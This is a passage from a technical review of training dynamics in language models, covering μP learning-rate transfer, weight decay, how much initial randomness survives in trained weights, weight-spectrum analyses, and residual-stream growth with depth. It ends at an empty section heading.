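The main cause appears to be the size of the batches. Each one contained 1,048,576 tokens, and every token's gradient affects the output at every other token. Take one unit trained by plain gradient descent, with input $x_b$ and error signal $e_b$ at token $b$, and let $B$ be the number of tokens in the batch. One step changes the unit's output at token $i$ by

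$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big[\,e_i\,\|x_i\|^2 + \sum_{b\neq i} e_b\,(x_b\cdot x_i)\Big] .$$

The first term is the token's own effect, and the sum is interference from the others. If the input entries are of order 1, then $\|x_i\|^2$ is about $n$. If the tokens' inputs and error signals are also independent, each term in the sum is about $\sqrt{n}$ with a random sign, and the sum is about $\sqrt{Bn}$. The interference is therefore about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times the token's own effect, which is $\sqrt{512}$, or about 23, at a width of 2,048. The infinite-width limit does not include this effect because the batch size stays fixed while $n$ goes to infinity.

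The gradients of different tokens are not really independent, especially early in training. Kosson and colleagues describe their agreement by a signal-to-noise ratio $\varphi$, which compares the squared length of the average gradient with the typical squared deviation from it. In their simplified model,

$$\alpha_\Delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{B} + \frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi}} .$$

If $\varphi = 0.1$, the last term dominates and $\alpha_\Delta$ is about 0.3 at both widths. The alignment ratio is then 3.8 times larger at width 2,048 than at width 128, close to the factor of 4 that μP assumes. If $\varphi$ falls to zero, $\alpha_\Delta$ drops to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same as for random weights, and the ratio is 1 at both widths. This explains how the assumptions of μP can hold briefly even with enormous batches. However, the model covers a single unit trained with plain gradient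 descent, and the experiments used Adam.

Batch size may also help reconcile these results with those of Vyas and colleagues. Their transformers trained on batches of 32 sequences, or 4,096 tokens at a length of 128 tokens per sequence. At a width of 4,000, the interference would be only about as large as a token's own effect. Their language experiments were therefore much closer than large-model pretraining to the conditions that μP assumes.

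### Why learning rates transfer anyway

If μP scales updates wrongly for most of training, its success needs another explanation. Kosson and colleagues attribute it largely to weight decay. AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Let $\rho$ be the typical size of a weight. If the updates are roughly at right angles to the current weights, each step adds $\eta^2$ to $\rho^2$ and the decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\rho^2$. The two balance when

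$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\eta}{\rho} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda} .$$

Late in training, the relative update $\eta/\rho$ therefore depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. If a model is $m$ times as wide as the one used for tuning, μP divides $\eta$ by $m$. Standard weight decay leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, so the relative updates end up smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. Since the alignment ratio is now about 1 at every width, the wider model's representations change too slowly. Independent weight decay multiplies $\lambda$ by $m$, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant. This cancels the scaling that μP imposed, so both models learn at the same pace.

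The best learning rates, given here before μP divides them by the width ratio, fit this account:

| Width | Independent weight decay | Standard weight decay | No weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 2,048 with independent weight decay, but was eight times too low for the wider model with standard weight decay. Once tuned, the largest models reached almost the same loss with either method, 2.801 and 2.798, so the choice mainly affects whether a search on a small model finds the right learning rate for a large one. The model without weight decay did slightly worse, at 2.815. Its weights keep growing by an amount proportional to the learning rate. Its updates are also proportional to the learning rate, so their size relative to the weights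 gradually stops depending on it.

Kosson and colleagues also tested the scaling directly with an optimiser that holds the length of the weight vectors fixed, so that the learning rate sets the relative update. The best relative update shrank with width roughly as μP predicts in runs of 100 steps, but hardly changed with width in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps.

They conclude that μP with independent weight decay works mainly as a form of warmup, the common practice of starting with a small learning rate and raising it. At width 2,048, μP makes the first relative updates 16 times smaller than they would be without it, which suits the high alignment ratio at the start. As the weights shrink towards their equilibrium size, the relative updates grow to the size they would have had without μP.

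If so, a different warmup should be able to replace μP. Without μP, linear warmup of the learning rate over the first 10 or 50 per cent of training gave poor transfer. Adding a factor that rose exponentially from 1/16 to 1 gave good transfer, although this warmup needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. The residual networks did not need the extra warmup.

### Other measurements of alignment

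An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), questioned the alignment assumptions. It measured $1+\log_n \alpha_W$, which is 0.5 when the weights are independent of the inputs and 1 when they are fully aligned. In models with 1.9 billion parameters, this value started at 0.5 and changed throughout training. It peaked above 0.9 in the output layer under μP and stayed below about 0.8 in the fully connected layers inside the transformer blocks. At a width of 4,096, a value of 0.8 would mean a weight alignment 12 times that of random weights. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) tracked the same quantity in the output layer of models with 3 billion parameters and found that adding weight decay barely affected how it changed during training.

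Even so, rules that assume full alignment worked well for Adam. With separate learning rates for each type of layer, Everett and colleagues found that the best base rate barely changed with width under three of the four scalings they tried, in models of up to 26.8 billion parameters. Under rules that assume no alignment, the best base rate fell roughly as $n^{-0.6}$. The standard initialisation with these separate rates also beat μP, even when the standard model had 15.3 billion parameters and the μP model had 26.8 billion. Because the base rate transferred across widths under several scalings, successful transfer is not specific evidence for μP.

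These models were trained without weight decay, so their learning rates may have transferred for the reason Kosson's group gives. Another experiment fits that group's account better. When Everett and colleagues made Adam's updates proportional to the current size of the weights, rules that assume no alignment gave lower losses. With this version of Adam, those rules keep the learning rate the same at every width.

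Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They found that update alignment in transformers barely depended on width even after about 2,000 batches, as infinite-width theory predicts. But they measured the total change in the weights since initialisation instead of the latest update, and divided by that change's largest singular value instead of the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

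Suppose an update acts with equal strength on $r$ directions and the inputs lie along one of them. The alignment is 1 by the measure of Haas and colleagues and $1/\sqrt{r}$ by that of Kosson and colleagues. The Haas measure is a better test of whether learned changes line up with the inputs, but the Kosson measure is closer to the engineer's problem, because Adam's learning rate fixes the update's Frobenius norm (the root of its summed squared entries) and not its largest singular value. Because the measures differ, both findings can be correct.

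Haas and colleagues also explain why networks can learn features without μP. With the standard random initialization and one learning rate for all layers, squared error limits the learning rate to order $1/n$, which puts a very wide network in the kernel limit. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the output is the difference between predicted and correct probabilities, which stays bounded however large the outputs become. Plain gradient descent is then stable at a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the hidden layers after the first keep learning features at any width.

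### Later explanations of transfer

Kalra and Barkeshli trace most of the advantage of μP under AdamW to the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. They tested all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and the standard setup, in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Correcting the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make the standard setup match μP. This finding does not explain the results of Kosson and colleagues, who kept that learning rate the same at every width when they compared types of weight decay.

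Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments limit how much weight decay can explain. Some stable setups transferred learning rates without it, and adding it did not fix an unstable one. When training length grew in proportion to the number of parameters, stronger weight decay made wide models more sensitive to errors in the learning rate. They suspect that nobody yet knows how to scale weight decay in this case, though they ran each configuration only once. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three conflicting published rules for scaling it.

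Evidence from other architectures is mixed. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found early signs of transfer with independent weight decay, but no clear benefit from weight decay in runs of 2,000 steps. It also cites Dey and colleagues (2025), who argue that $\eta\lambda$ may need to change with depth. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP with width-scaled weight decay transferred well to image models of other widths but not to a much deeper one.

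An infinite-width limit may not be enough to make hyperparameter transfer useful. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) gives artificial examples in which the best learning rate converges as width grows, but tuning a small model saves little computation. The paper conjectures that useful transfer also requires training to depend mainly on a few directions, and reports signs of this in real networks.

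Similar behaviour across widths is therefore weak evidence that a network is close to its initialisation. For example, in the models Kosson and colleagues studied, alignment ratios differed between widths while the weights were still random, and became nearly equal only after training had broken the assumptions that hold at initialisation.

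## How much randomness remains in trained language-model weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can check its weights for randomness. A matrix that looks random may still contain its initial random values, or it may have lost nearly all of them and look random because of noise from training.

### How weight decay erases the initial weights

Weight decay limits how long the initial values can last. At each step $t$, AdamW multiplies the weights by $1-\eta_t\lambda$ and subtracts $\eta_t u_t$, where $u_t$ is Adam's rescaled gradient. After $T$ steps the weights are

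$$\theta_T = \Big[\prod_{t<T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\Big]\theta_0 \;-\; \sum_{t<T}\eta_t\Big[\prod_{t<s<T}(1-\eta_s\lambda)\Big]u_t .$$

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes the trained weights as a weighted average of the initial weights $\theta_0$ and all later updates. The fraction of $\theta_0$ that remains is close to $\exp(-\lambda\sum_t\eta_t)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Language-model developers typically set $\lambda$ to 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). With that value and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, about 5 per cent of the initial weights remains after 100,000 steps and about 0.01 per cent after 300,000.

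In practice, the learning rate changes during training, so the fraction of the initial weights that remains depends on the whole schedule. If the rate follows a cosine curve from 0.0003 down to a tenth of that, its average is 0.000165. About 19 per cent of the initial weights then remains after 100,000 steps and 0.7 per cent after 300,000. With a weight decay of 0.01 and a constant rate, 74 per cent would remain after 100,000 steps.

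Meanwhile, the updates accumulate until they balance the weight decay. Kosson and colleagues describe this balance, in which a typical weight settles at a size of $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, whatever its initial size, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. For a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, this is about 0.039. At a width of 4,096, a typical weight starts at about 0.016, and after 100,000 steps its initial part has shrunk to 0.0008, or 2 per cent of the weight's final size. Any random-looking bulk in such a matrix must therefore come almost entirely from the updates.

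Updates can add randomness because each carries sampling noise from a random batch of text. This noise also fades. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that an update's contribution shrinks exponentially over a timescale of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or about 33,000 in this example, so most of the noise in the final weights would date from the last 100,000 steps.

In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) show that, under their assumptions, the random-looking part of the weights vanishes and only the spikes remain when training with a penalty on squared weights converges. Language-model training stops well before it converges, and each batch adds new noise as long as the learning rate is above zero.

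### Comparing models with their saved initial weights

The developers of Pythia saved its weights from the first step, so researchers can check how much of the initial randomness remains after training. The clearest case is the padding rows of the embedding matrix, which correspond to no token. They receive no gradient from the data, so only weight decay acts on them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined three variants of Pythia-160M and found that every padding row had shrunk but kept almost exactly its original direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 to its starting value. They also noticed from the amount of shrinkage that two versions of the training software used different learning-rate schedules.

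They also found that in these three variants, the weights saved at step 0 were not the ones that training started from. By step 1, a different set, identical to that of the original Pythia-160M, had replaced them. If compared with the weights saved at step 0, the final weights would seem to have lost all trace of their starting values because of this replacement, not because of learning.

For embeddings that do receive gradients, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured the average cosine similarity between each token's current and initial vectors:

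| Model | Point in training | Input embeddings | Output embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B-0724 | 20,000 steps | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 50,000 steps | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-1B | End | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Shrinking a vector uniformly does not change its cosine similarity to its initial value, so these figures reflect what the updates have added in other directions. A similarity of 0.32 means that about 10 per cent of a vector's squared length still lies along its initial direction. That share is small, but the similarity is far above chance, since two unrelated vectors with 2,048 entries, the width of Pythia-1B, would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative.

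Input embeddings are a special case because each one gets a gradient from the data only when its token appears in the batch, so the vectors of rare tokens move less. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the attention and feedforward matrices, although Pythia's saved weights would make it easy.

The initialisation can also leave traces in a model's behaviour. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that random initial weights give each model slight preferences for particular tokens, and that these preferences stay detectable throughout later training. Tang and colleagues trained a teacher model to favour an animal, trained a student on number sequences generated by the teacher, and counted how often the student's preference for the animal rose above that of every control. Among Pythia models, this happened in 47 per cent of runs when teacher and student shared their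 initial weights but not the order of their data, and in 19 per cent when they shared neither. Among OLMo models trained on different text, the figure was 37 per cent whether or not teacher and student shared their initial weights.

*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with different initial weights at points between 10 billion and 1 trillion training tokens, and found that their behaviour converged. Even where a difference persists, it does not prove that the trained weights still contain the initial values. The initial weights affect the first updates, which affect later ones, so their influence can remain after training has replaced the values themselves.

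### Why a histogram says little about independence

A histogram of a trained matrix's entries can form a bell curve even if the weights are no longer independent, because each weight is a sum of many small updates and such sums tend to be Gaussian. The histogram also ignores the weights' positions, so shuffling a layer's weights leaves it unchanged. Yet in experiments by Frankle and colleagues, shuffling removed the entire benefit of early training.

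A matrix can be highly structured even when the distribution of its entries looks random. An extreme example is the product of one 4,096 × 100 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers and the transpose of another. Each of the product's 16.8 million entries is a sum of 100 random terms, so their histogram is hard to tell from a bell curve by eye. Yet about 820,000 numbers determine all the entries, and 3,996 of the 4,096 singular values are zero. The matrix's output therefore depends only on the part of the input that lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, which can be seen from the singular values but not from the histogram.

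### Random-matrix tests on image classifiers

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) tested the singular values and vectors of trained networks. Their smallest network had three hidden layers of 512 units and was trained on CIFAR-10. They also tested AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet.

One test concerns the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix these values rarely lie very close together. After rescaling to make the average gap 1, the gap $s$ closely follows

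$$P(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

Under this formula, only 0.8 per cent of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with 9.5 per cent for points scattered independently along a line. None of the trained layers tested deviated significantly from the formula.

Another test counts the singular values in longer stretches of the spectrum. For stretches that contain 10 on average, the variance of the count is about 0.9 in a random matrix and 10 for independent points. The trained layers also stayed close to the random-matrix prediction in this test.

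In a random matrix, the entries of each singular vector look like Gaussian draws. The same was true of most singular vectors in the trained matrices, but not of those belonging to the largest singular values. These few values were also larger than the rest, which roughly followed the Marchenko-Pastur law, although the researchers had to adjust the curve to fit them. They concluded that most of each matrix is random and that the learned information lies mainly in the largest singular values and their vectors.

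The tests on gaps and counts are weak evidence for this, because matrices with a lot of structure can pass them. Random units with a learned covariance, as in the rainbow model, typically have the same local spacing as fully independent weights. In a clearer example from Thamm and colleagues, a network that learns to copy a teacher with random weights can do so perfectly and still pass every test.

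Their lazy network shows how the tests can miss learning in practice. Its second hidden layer passed all of them, but restoring that layer's initial weights lowered the network's accuracy from 50.4 to 42.3 per cent. When the researchers subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones, the leading singular vectors of the difference, which the original bulk had hidden, were clearly not random.

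The fully connected networks were trained without weight decay, so their random bulk could well consist of the initial weights. That explanation does not apply to a language model trained for several hundred thousand steps with AdamW, which uses weight decay.

### Three language models

*Small Singular Values Matter*, by the same researchers, examined Pythia-410M, Llama-3.1-8B and BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The query, key and value matrices, which control which tokens an attention head attends to and what it copies from them, had many singular values above the random range. The attention-output matrices, which write the heads' results back into the residual stream, mostly stayed close to the Marchenko-Pastur curve. In Pythia, later layers had more large singular values than early ones.

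They interpret the attention-output matrices as having stayed near their initial state. This does not follow from the spectrum, especially since they fitted the curve using each matrix's final variance. Pythia's training history also suggests otherwise, because the attention-output matrix in layer 10 gained some structure and lost it before it came to look random. After 1,000 steps, its largest singular vectors had aligned with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary, but this alignment later faded.

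In the other matrices, this alignment was strongest for the singular vectors whose singular values fell outside the random range. Some singular vectors in BERT had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with one of the inputs' main directions. For a random vector, the highest cosine similarity with any of the 768 directions would be about 0.12.

Noise can produce some of the alignment that the researchers take as a sign of learned features, so alignment alone is not enough to distinguish useful learning from accumulated noise. In plain gradient descent, each example changes a unit's weights by a multiple of that example's input vector. Even if the multiples were random, the changes would build up most along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

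Comparing existing models could show where the bulk comes from. The PolyPythia suite includes variants of Pythia-160M that share their initial weights but were trained on the data in different orders. The bulks of two such models should be correlated if they are remnants of initialisation, but only weakly correlated if they are mostly noise from recent batches. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

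### Removing singular values

Another way to test whether a random-looking part matters is to remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. The researchers sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix from largest to smallest and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

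Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did a lot of damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage decreased steadily as the removed values got smaller. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the feedforward matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a group from the middle.

One possible explanation is the shape of the matrices. A square random matrix has many singular values near zero, so even before training it shrinks inputs along some directions almost to zero. Pythia's feedforward matrices are four times as long on one side as on the other, and all their singular values start well above zero. Training can suppress a direction in such a matrix by making its singular value unusually small. Setting that value to zero changes how the network has learned to weight that direction relative to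 the others.

Fine-tuning also changes which singular values matter. Removing BERT's smallest singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions changed its accuracy by no more than the variation between runs, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply.

Untrained random weights can be essential to a network because later layers adapt to them. In one experiment, researchers trained two fully connected image classifiers, keeping the first two layers of one frozen at their random values. The frozen network reached 46 per cent accuracy and the other 53.5 per cent. The researchers then removed singular values from the first two layers of both networks until their sum had fallen by 80 per cent. The fully trained network still reached 50 per cent accuracy, but the frozen one fell to chance. A drop in accuracy after removing part of a weight matrix therefore does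 not show that training put information in that part.

Berlyand and colleagues faced this problem when pruning a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The fitted random bulk contained 99.73 per cent of the spectrum in one of its matrices and 73 per cent in another, where the fit was much poorer. They compared several ways of pruning half the model's weights, each followed by brief retraining. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy from 85.11 to 81.67 per cent. A method that targeted the random-looking part reached 82.57 per cent. Their best method, which used the random-matrix fit mainly to decide how much to prune in each layer, reached 83.37 per cent. They describe directly removing everything below the edge of the random bulk as too coarse, and do not claim that all of it is noise.

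### The heavy-tail account

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a different picture of trained weights. They accept that small or older networks have a random bulk with a few spikes, but argue that in well-trained modern networks no clear boundary separates signal from noise. Instead, the large eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W$, which are the squared singular values of $W$, follow a power law,

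$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha = 2$, half as many eigenvalues exceed $2\lambda$ as exceed $\lambda$, for any $\lambda$ in the tail. The Marchenko-Pastur law has no such tail. In this account, a smaller exponent reflects stronger correlations among the weights, $\alpha = 2$ marks ideal learning, and a layer with $\alpha$ below 2 has begun to overfit.

Martin and Hinrichs (2025) offer a theoretical basis for these rules in *SETOL*. They treat a trained layer as a teacher and calculate how well random students resembling it would perform. They call the theory semi-empirical because the calculation requires the layer's measured spectrum as an input. The theory also gives a second condition for an ideal layer, based on renormalisation methods from physics.

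Their main evidence is that the exponents of pretrained image and language models track trends in test accuracy, even though they can be calculated without data. Other researchers have used the exponents to choose learning rates and pruning levels for individual layers. The direct tests of the theory's assumptions are narrower and rely on a three-layer network, where Martin and Hinrichs report excellent agreement. For large models, the tests mainly check whether the two conditions for an ideal layer agree.

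Thamm and colleagues questioned whether the tails follow power laws. They estimated the exponent separately at different points along the tail, because a true power law has the same exponent throughout. In most of their networks, the exponent varied. In one layer of VGG19, it was about 1 for moderately large eigenvalues and about 2 for the largest. A formal test on eight layers from four networks rejected a power law in six. One of the rejected layers had a fitted exponent of 2.07, close to the supposed ideal, but a power law with an exponential cut-off described it better.

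A fitting program returns an exponent even when the data do not follow a power law. Thamm and colleagues therefore regard $\alpha$ as a rough summary of a spectrum's shape, not as a property of its tail. The summary can still be useful for comparing models, but if the tail does not follow a power law, there is less reason to treat $\alpha = 2$ as a boundary.

### Spectra of OLMo 2 models

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) followed these spectra in much larger training runs. They trained OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens. They also examined released OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens.

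After 20 billion tokens, the attention heads had begun to develop the tail that Martin and Mahoney describe. From 100 billion tokens on, their spectra developed isolated large values and several narrow peaks. Neither the Marchenko-Pastur law nor a power law fits these shapes well, and the released models' spectra have the same shapes. The spectra of the feedforward matrices stayed closer to a power law, but the fit got worse as training continued and the models improved. Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail may be necessary for good performance but is not sufficient.

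The exponent also failed as a guide to individual heads. The researchers took a model that had been trained further on mathematics, restored its heads one after another to their state before that training, and measured its score on maths problems. Ordering the heads by simple spectral measures, including how well a power law fitted, worked about as well as ordering them at random.

This further training barely changed the singular values. When the researchers put the old singular values back into the newly trained matrices, the models performed just as well as before. The training had mostly rotated the singular vectors, especially those near the peaks in the spectrum, so a test based only on singular values would have missed nearly all of the change.

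The weight changes may be more revealing, as they were in the lazy image network. In *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared the changes in its query and value matrices with a random Gaussian matrix. They rearranged each matrix into an array with many short dimensions, split the array in two at successive points, and calculated an entropy from the singular values at each split. For a random matrix, the entropy rises steadily towards the middle split. The fine-tuning changes followed a similar curve but dipped in the middle. When all the weights were trained, the dip almost disappeared from the value matrices by the end of training but remained clear in the query matrices.

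## Which initialisation-time predictions hold for signals in trained language models

Two models with equally random-looking weights can process signals very differently, so weight spectra can't show which predictions about signals still hold after training. Anyone can test these predictions directly by recording an open-weight model's activations. In tests so far, calculations made at initialisation have been better at predicting whether a network will train than at describing the trained network.

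### How the residual stream grows with depth

In most language models, each block (an attention or feedforward layer) rescales what it reads from the residual stream to a fixed length before processing it, an arrangement called pre-layer normalisation, or pre-LN:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Norm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream. Before training, the blocks are independent and all receive inputs of the same length, so each adds a vector of about the same length in a direction unrelated to the others. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) sets that length to 1, which makes the expected squared length of the stream after $L$ blocks equal to $L$. The next block then adds a vector $1/\sqrt{L}$ times as long as the stream. After 4 blocks the ratio is a half, and after 64 it is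 an eighth.

Late blocks are therefore weak from the start. Training could strengthen them by enlarging their weights, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that weight decay discourages this. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that a block with a larger output also increases the norm of the residual stream, which makes it harder for every later block to have an effect.

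In pre-LN models, the predicted linear growth of variance with depth does not hold after training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Peri-LN* that the variance of the residual stream in a model with 1.5 billion parameters grew roughly linearly with depth at initialisation, but exponentially by the time the model had trained on 6.3 billion tokens. Models with 400 million and 3.2 billion parameters behaved similarly. In the older post-LN arrangement, which normalises the stream itself after each addition, the variance stayed roughly constant with depth both before and after training.

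Scaling down the initial feedforward weights did not prevent this growth in a smaller experiment. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters. The variance in its deeper layers began to climb after about 2,000 steps and reached about 175 in the last layer. It climbed to a similar level when they divided the initial feedforward weights by $\sqrt{2L}$ (about 4.9 for 12 layers), a common way to keep the stream small.

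Exponential growth also tells us something about the blocks. Suppose a block adds a vector $r$ times as long as the stream, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two. The squared length of the stream is then multiplied by

$$1 + r^2 + 2cr .$$

In a random network $c$ is about zero and $r$ falls as $1/\sqrt{l}$ with the block number $l$, so the squared length of the stream grows linearly. For exponential growth, $r$ cannot keep falling towards zero. With $r = 0.3$ and $c = 0$, for instance, the squared length grows by 9 per cent per block, or about 31-fold over 40 blocks. Rapid growth of the stream therefore doesn't by itself show that the late blocks are weak, because their outputs may have grown along with it.

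### Whether growth explains weak late layers

The late layers of many trained models appear to contribute little on some tests. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B and LLaMA2-13B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Removing any one of many layers beyond the 18th had little effect. In BERT-Large, a post-LN model, removing late layers did more damage than removing early ones. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in the placement of normalisation, and found the same contrast.

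Their explanation starts from the derivative of a block,

$$\frac{\partial x_{l+1}}{\partial x_l} = I + \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)}{\partial x_l} .$$

The last factor is proportional to $1/\sigma_l$, where $\sigma_l^2$ is the variance of the stream. If the stream grows and the block does not change to compensate, the second term shrinks toward zero and the block approaches the identity, which passes its input on unchanged. Sun and colleagues plotted these derivatives for LLaMA2-7B and found that the deeper blocks were close to the identity.

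The supporting theory is less convincing. It assumes that activations and weights in every layer are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and it shows only that the variance grows at a rate between linear and exponential. The lemma's formula multiplies $\sigma_l^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma_l$ at each layer, which, taken literally, makes $\sigma_l^2$ grow as $l^2/4$, far more slowly than an exponential. The strongest conclusion, that even an infinite stack of late layers changes the gradient by at most a constant factor, requires exponential growth. Experiments show exponential growth only after training, when the weights are no longer independent and may have changed to compensate.

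Csordás and colleagues measured $r$ in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. The relative contributions stayed roughly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The random calculation instead predicts a steep fall over the first few layers and a gentle one later, with a drop of only 29 per cent between the middle and the end. The directions of the outputs also differed from the prediction. Much of the first half of the model tended to erase what the stream contained, and the second half tended to reinforce it, whereas independent outputs would have a cosine of zero with the stream.

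Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed what later layers computed and had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. But it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. They infer that the second half refines the next-token probabilities and computes little that the model reuses.

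Multiple-choice tests can miss what deeper layers contribute to reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that models in earlier studies kept over 80 per cent of their accuracy on classification tasks after losing 20 to 25 per cent of their layers, but kept less of their performance on maths problems that require several steps of written reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that early layers matter most when models are scored on the likelihood they assign to given answers, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating text.

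### Experiments that control the growth

If growth of the stream causes the weakness, limiting the growth should fix it. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. In their 130-million-parameter model, the scaling limited the variance to about 25, and removing late layers hurt performance more than it did without the scaling. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the scaling lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

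Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, could not reproduce the benefit of LayerNorm Scaling in longer training runs. The scaling changed the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in a model with 360 million parameters, and from 1.96 to 1.97 in one with 1.7 billion. The larger model trained on about 235 tokens per parameter, compared with 3 for the 7-billion-parameter model of Sun's group. In both of Kapl's models, the scaling moved computation towards earlier layers, the opposite of its intended effect.

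The calculation at initialisation suggests a reason. If a block's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the squared lengths of the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about 4 after 31 blocks. Block 32 adds a vector of length 0.18 to a stream of length 2, or 9 per cent of the stream's length. Without the scaling, it would add about 18 per cent. LayerNorm Scaling slows the growth of the stream, but at the start of training it weakens the late blocks even more. Training might reverse this, as it seems to have done in the 130-million-parameter model.

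Kapl's group also found a way to strengthen late layers without changing the normalisation. They started with a shallow pre-LN model and deepened it during training by inserting copies of its middle layers. On one artificial reasoning task, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models' accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. Their best grown model had the same loss as the ordinary model but scored 18.6 per cent on maths word problems, against 13.8 per cent. The strength of late layers in a pre-LN model therefore depends partly on how the model is trained.

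Other evidence still favours a role for growth. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes a design that keeps the main stream's size stable, and removing a layer from it raised the loss more than removing one from a pre-LN model did. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, two of whom also worked on the original paper, varied depth at a fixed width. To test a layer, they replaced it with its best linear approximation and counted it as useful if the loss rose by more than 10 per cent:

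| Layers | Parameters | Useful layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Variance in the last layer rose with model depth. Adding 20 layers produced only six more useful ones, though the paper's text gives somewhat different shares from its table (0.75 useful at 12 layers and 0.53 at 32). Muhtar and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay went with lower variance and more effective layers. This fits poorly with the argument that weight decay keeps late layers weak, although weight decay also limits the early layers' outputs, and therefore the length of the stream.

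Tests at much greater depth suggest that controlling the variance is not enough. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares models of up to 512 layers, each with its own best learning rate. Ordinary pre-LN models stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512. LayerNorm Scaling got worse earlier, beyond 96 layers. Peri-LN also got worse at a smaller depth than pre-LN, even though it normalises both the input and the output of each block and keeps the growth of the residual stream close to linear.

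### An alternative explanation for weak layers

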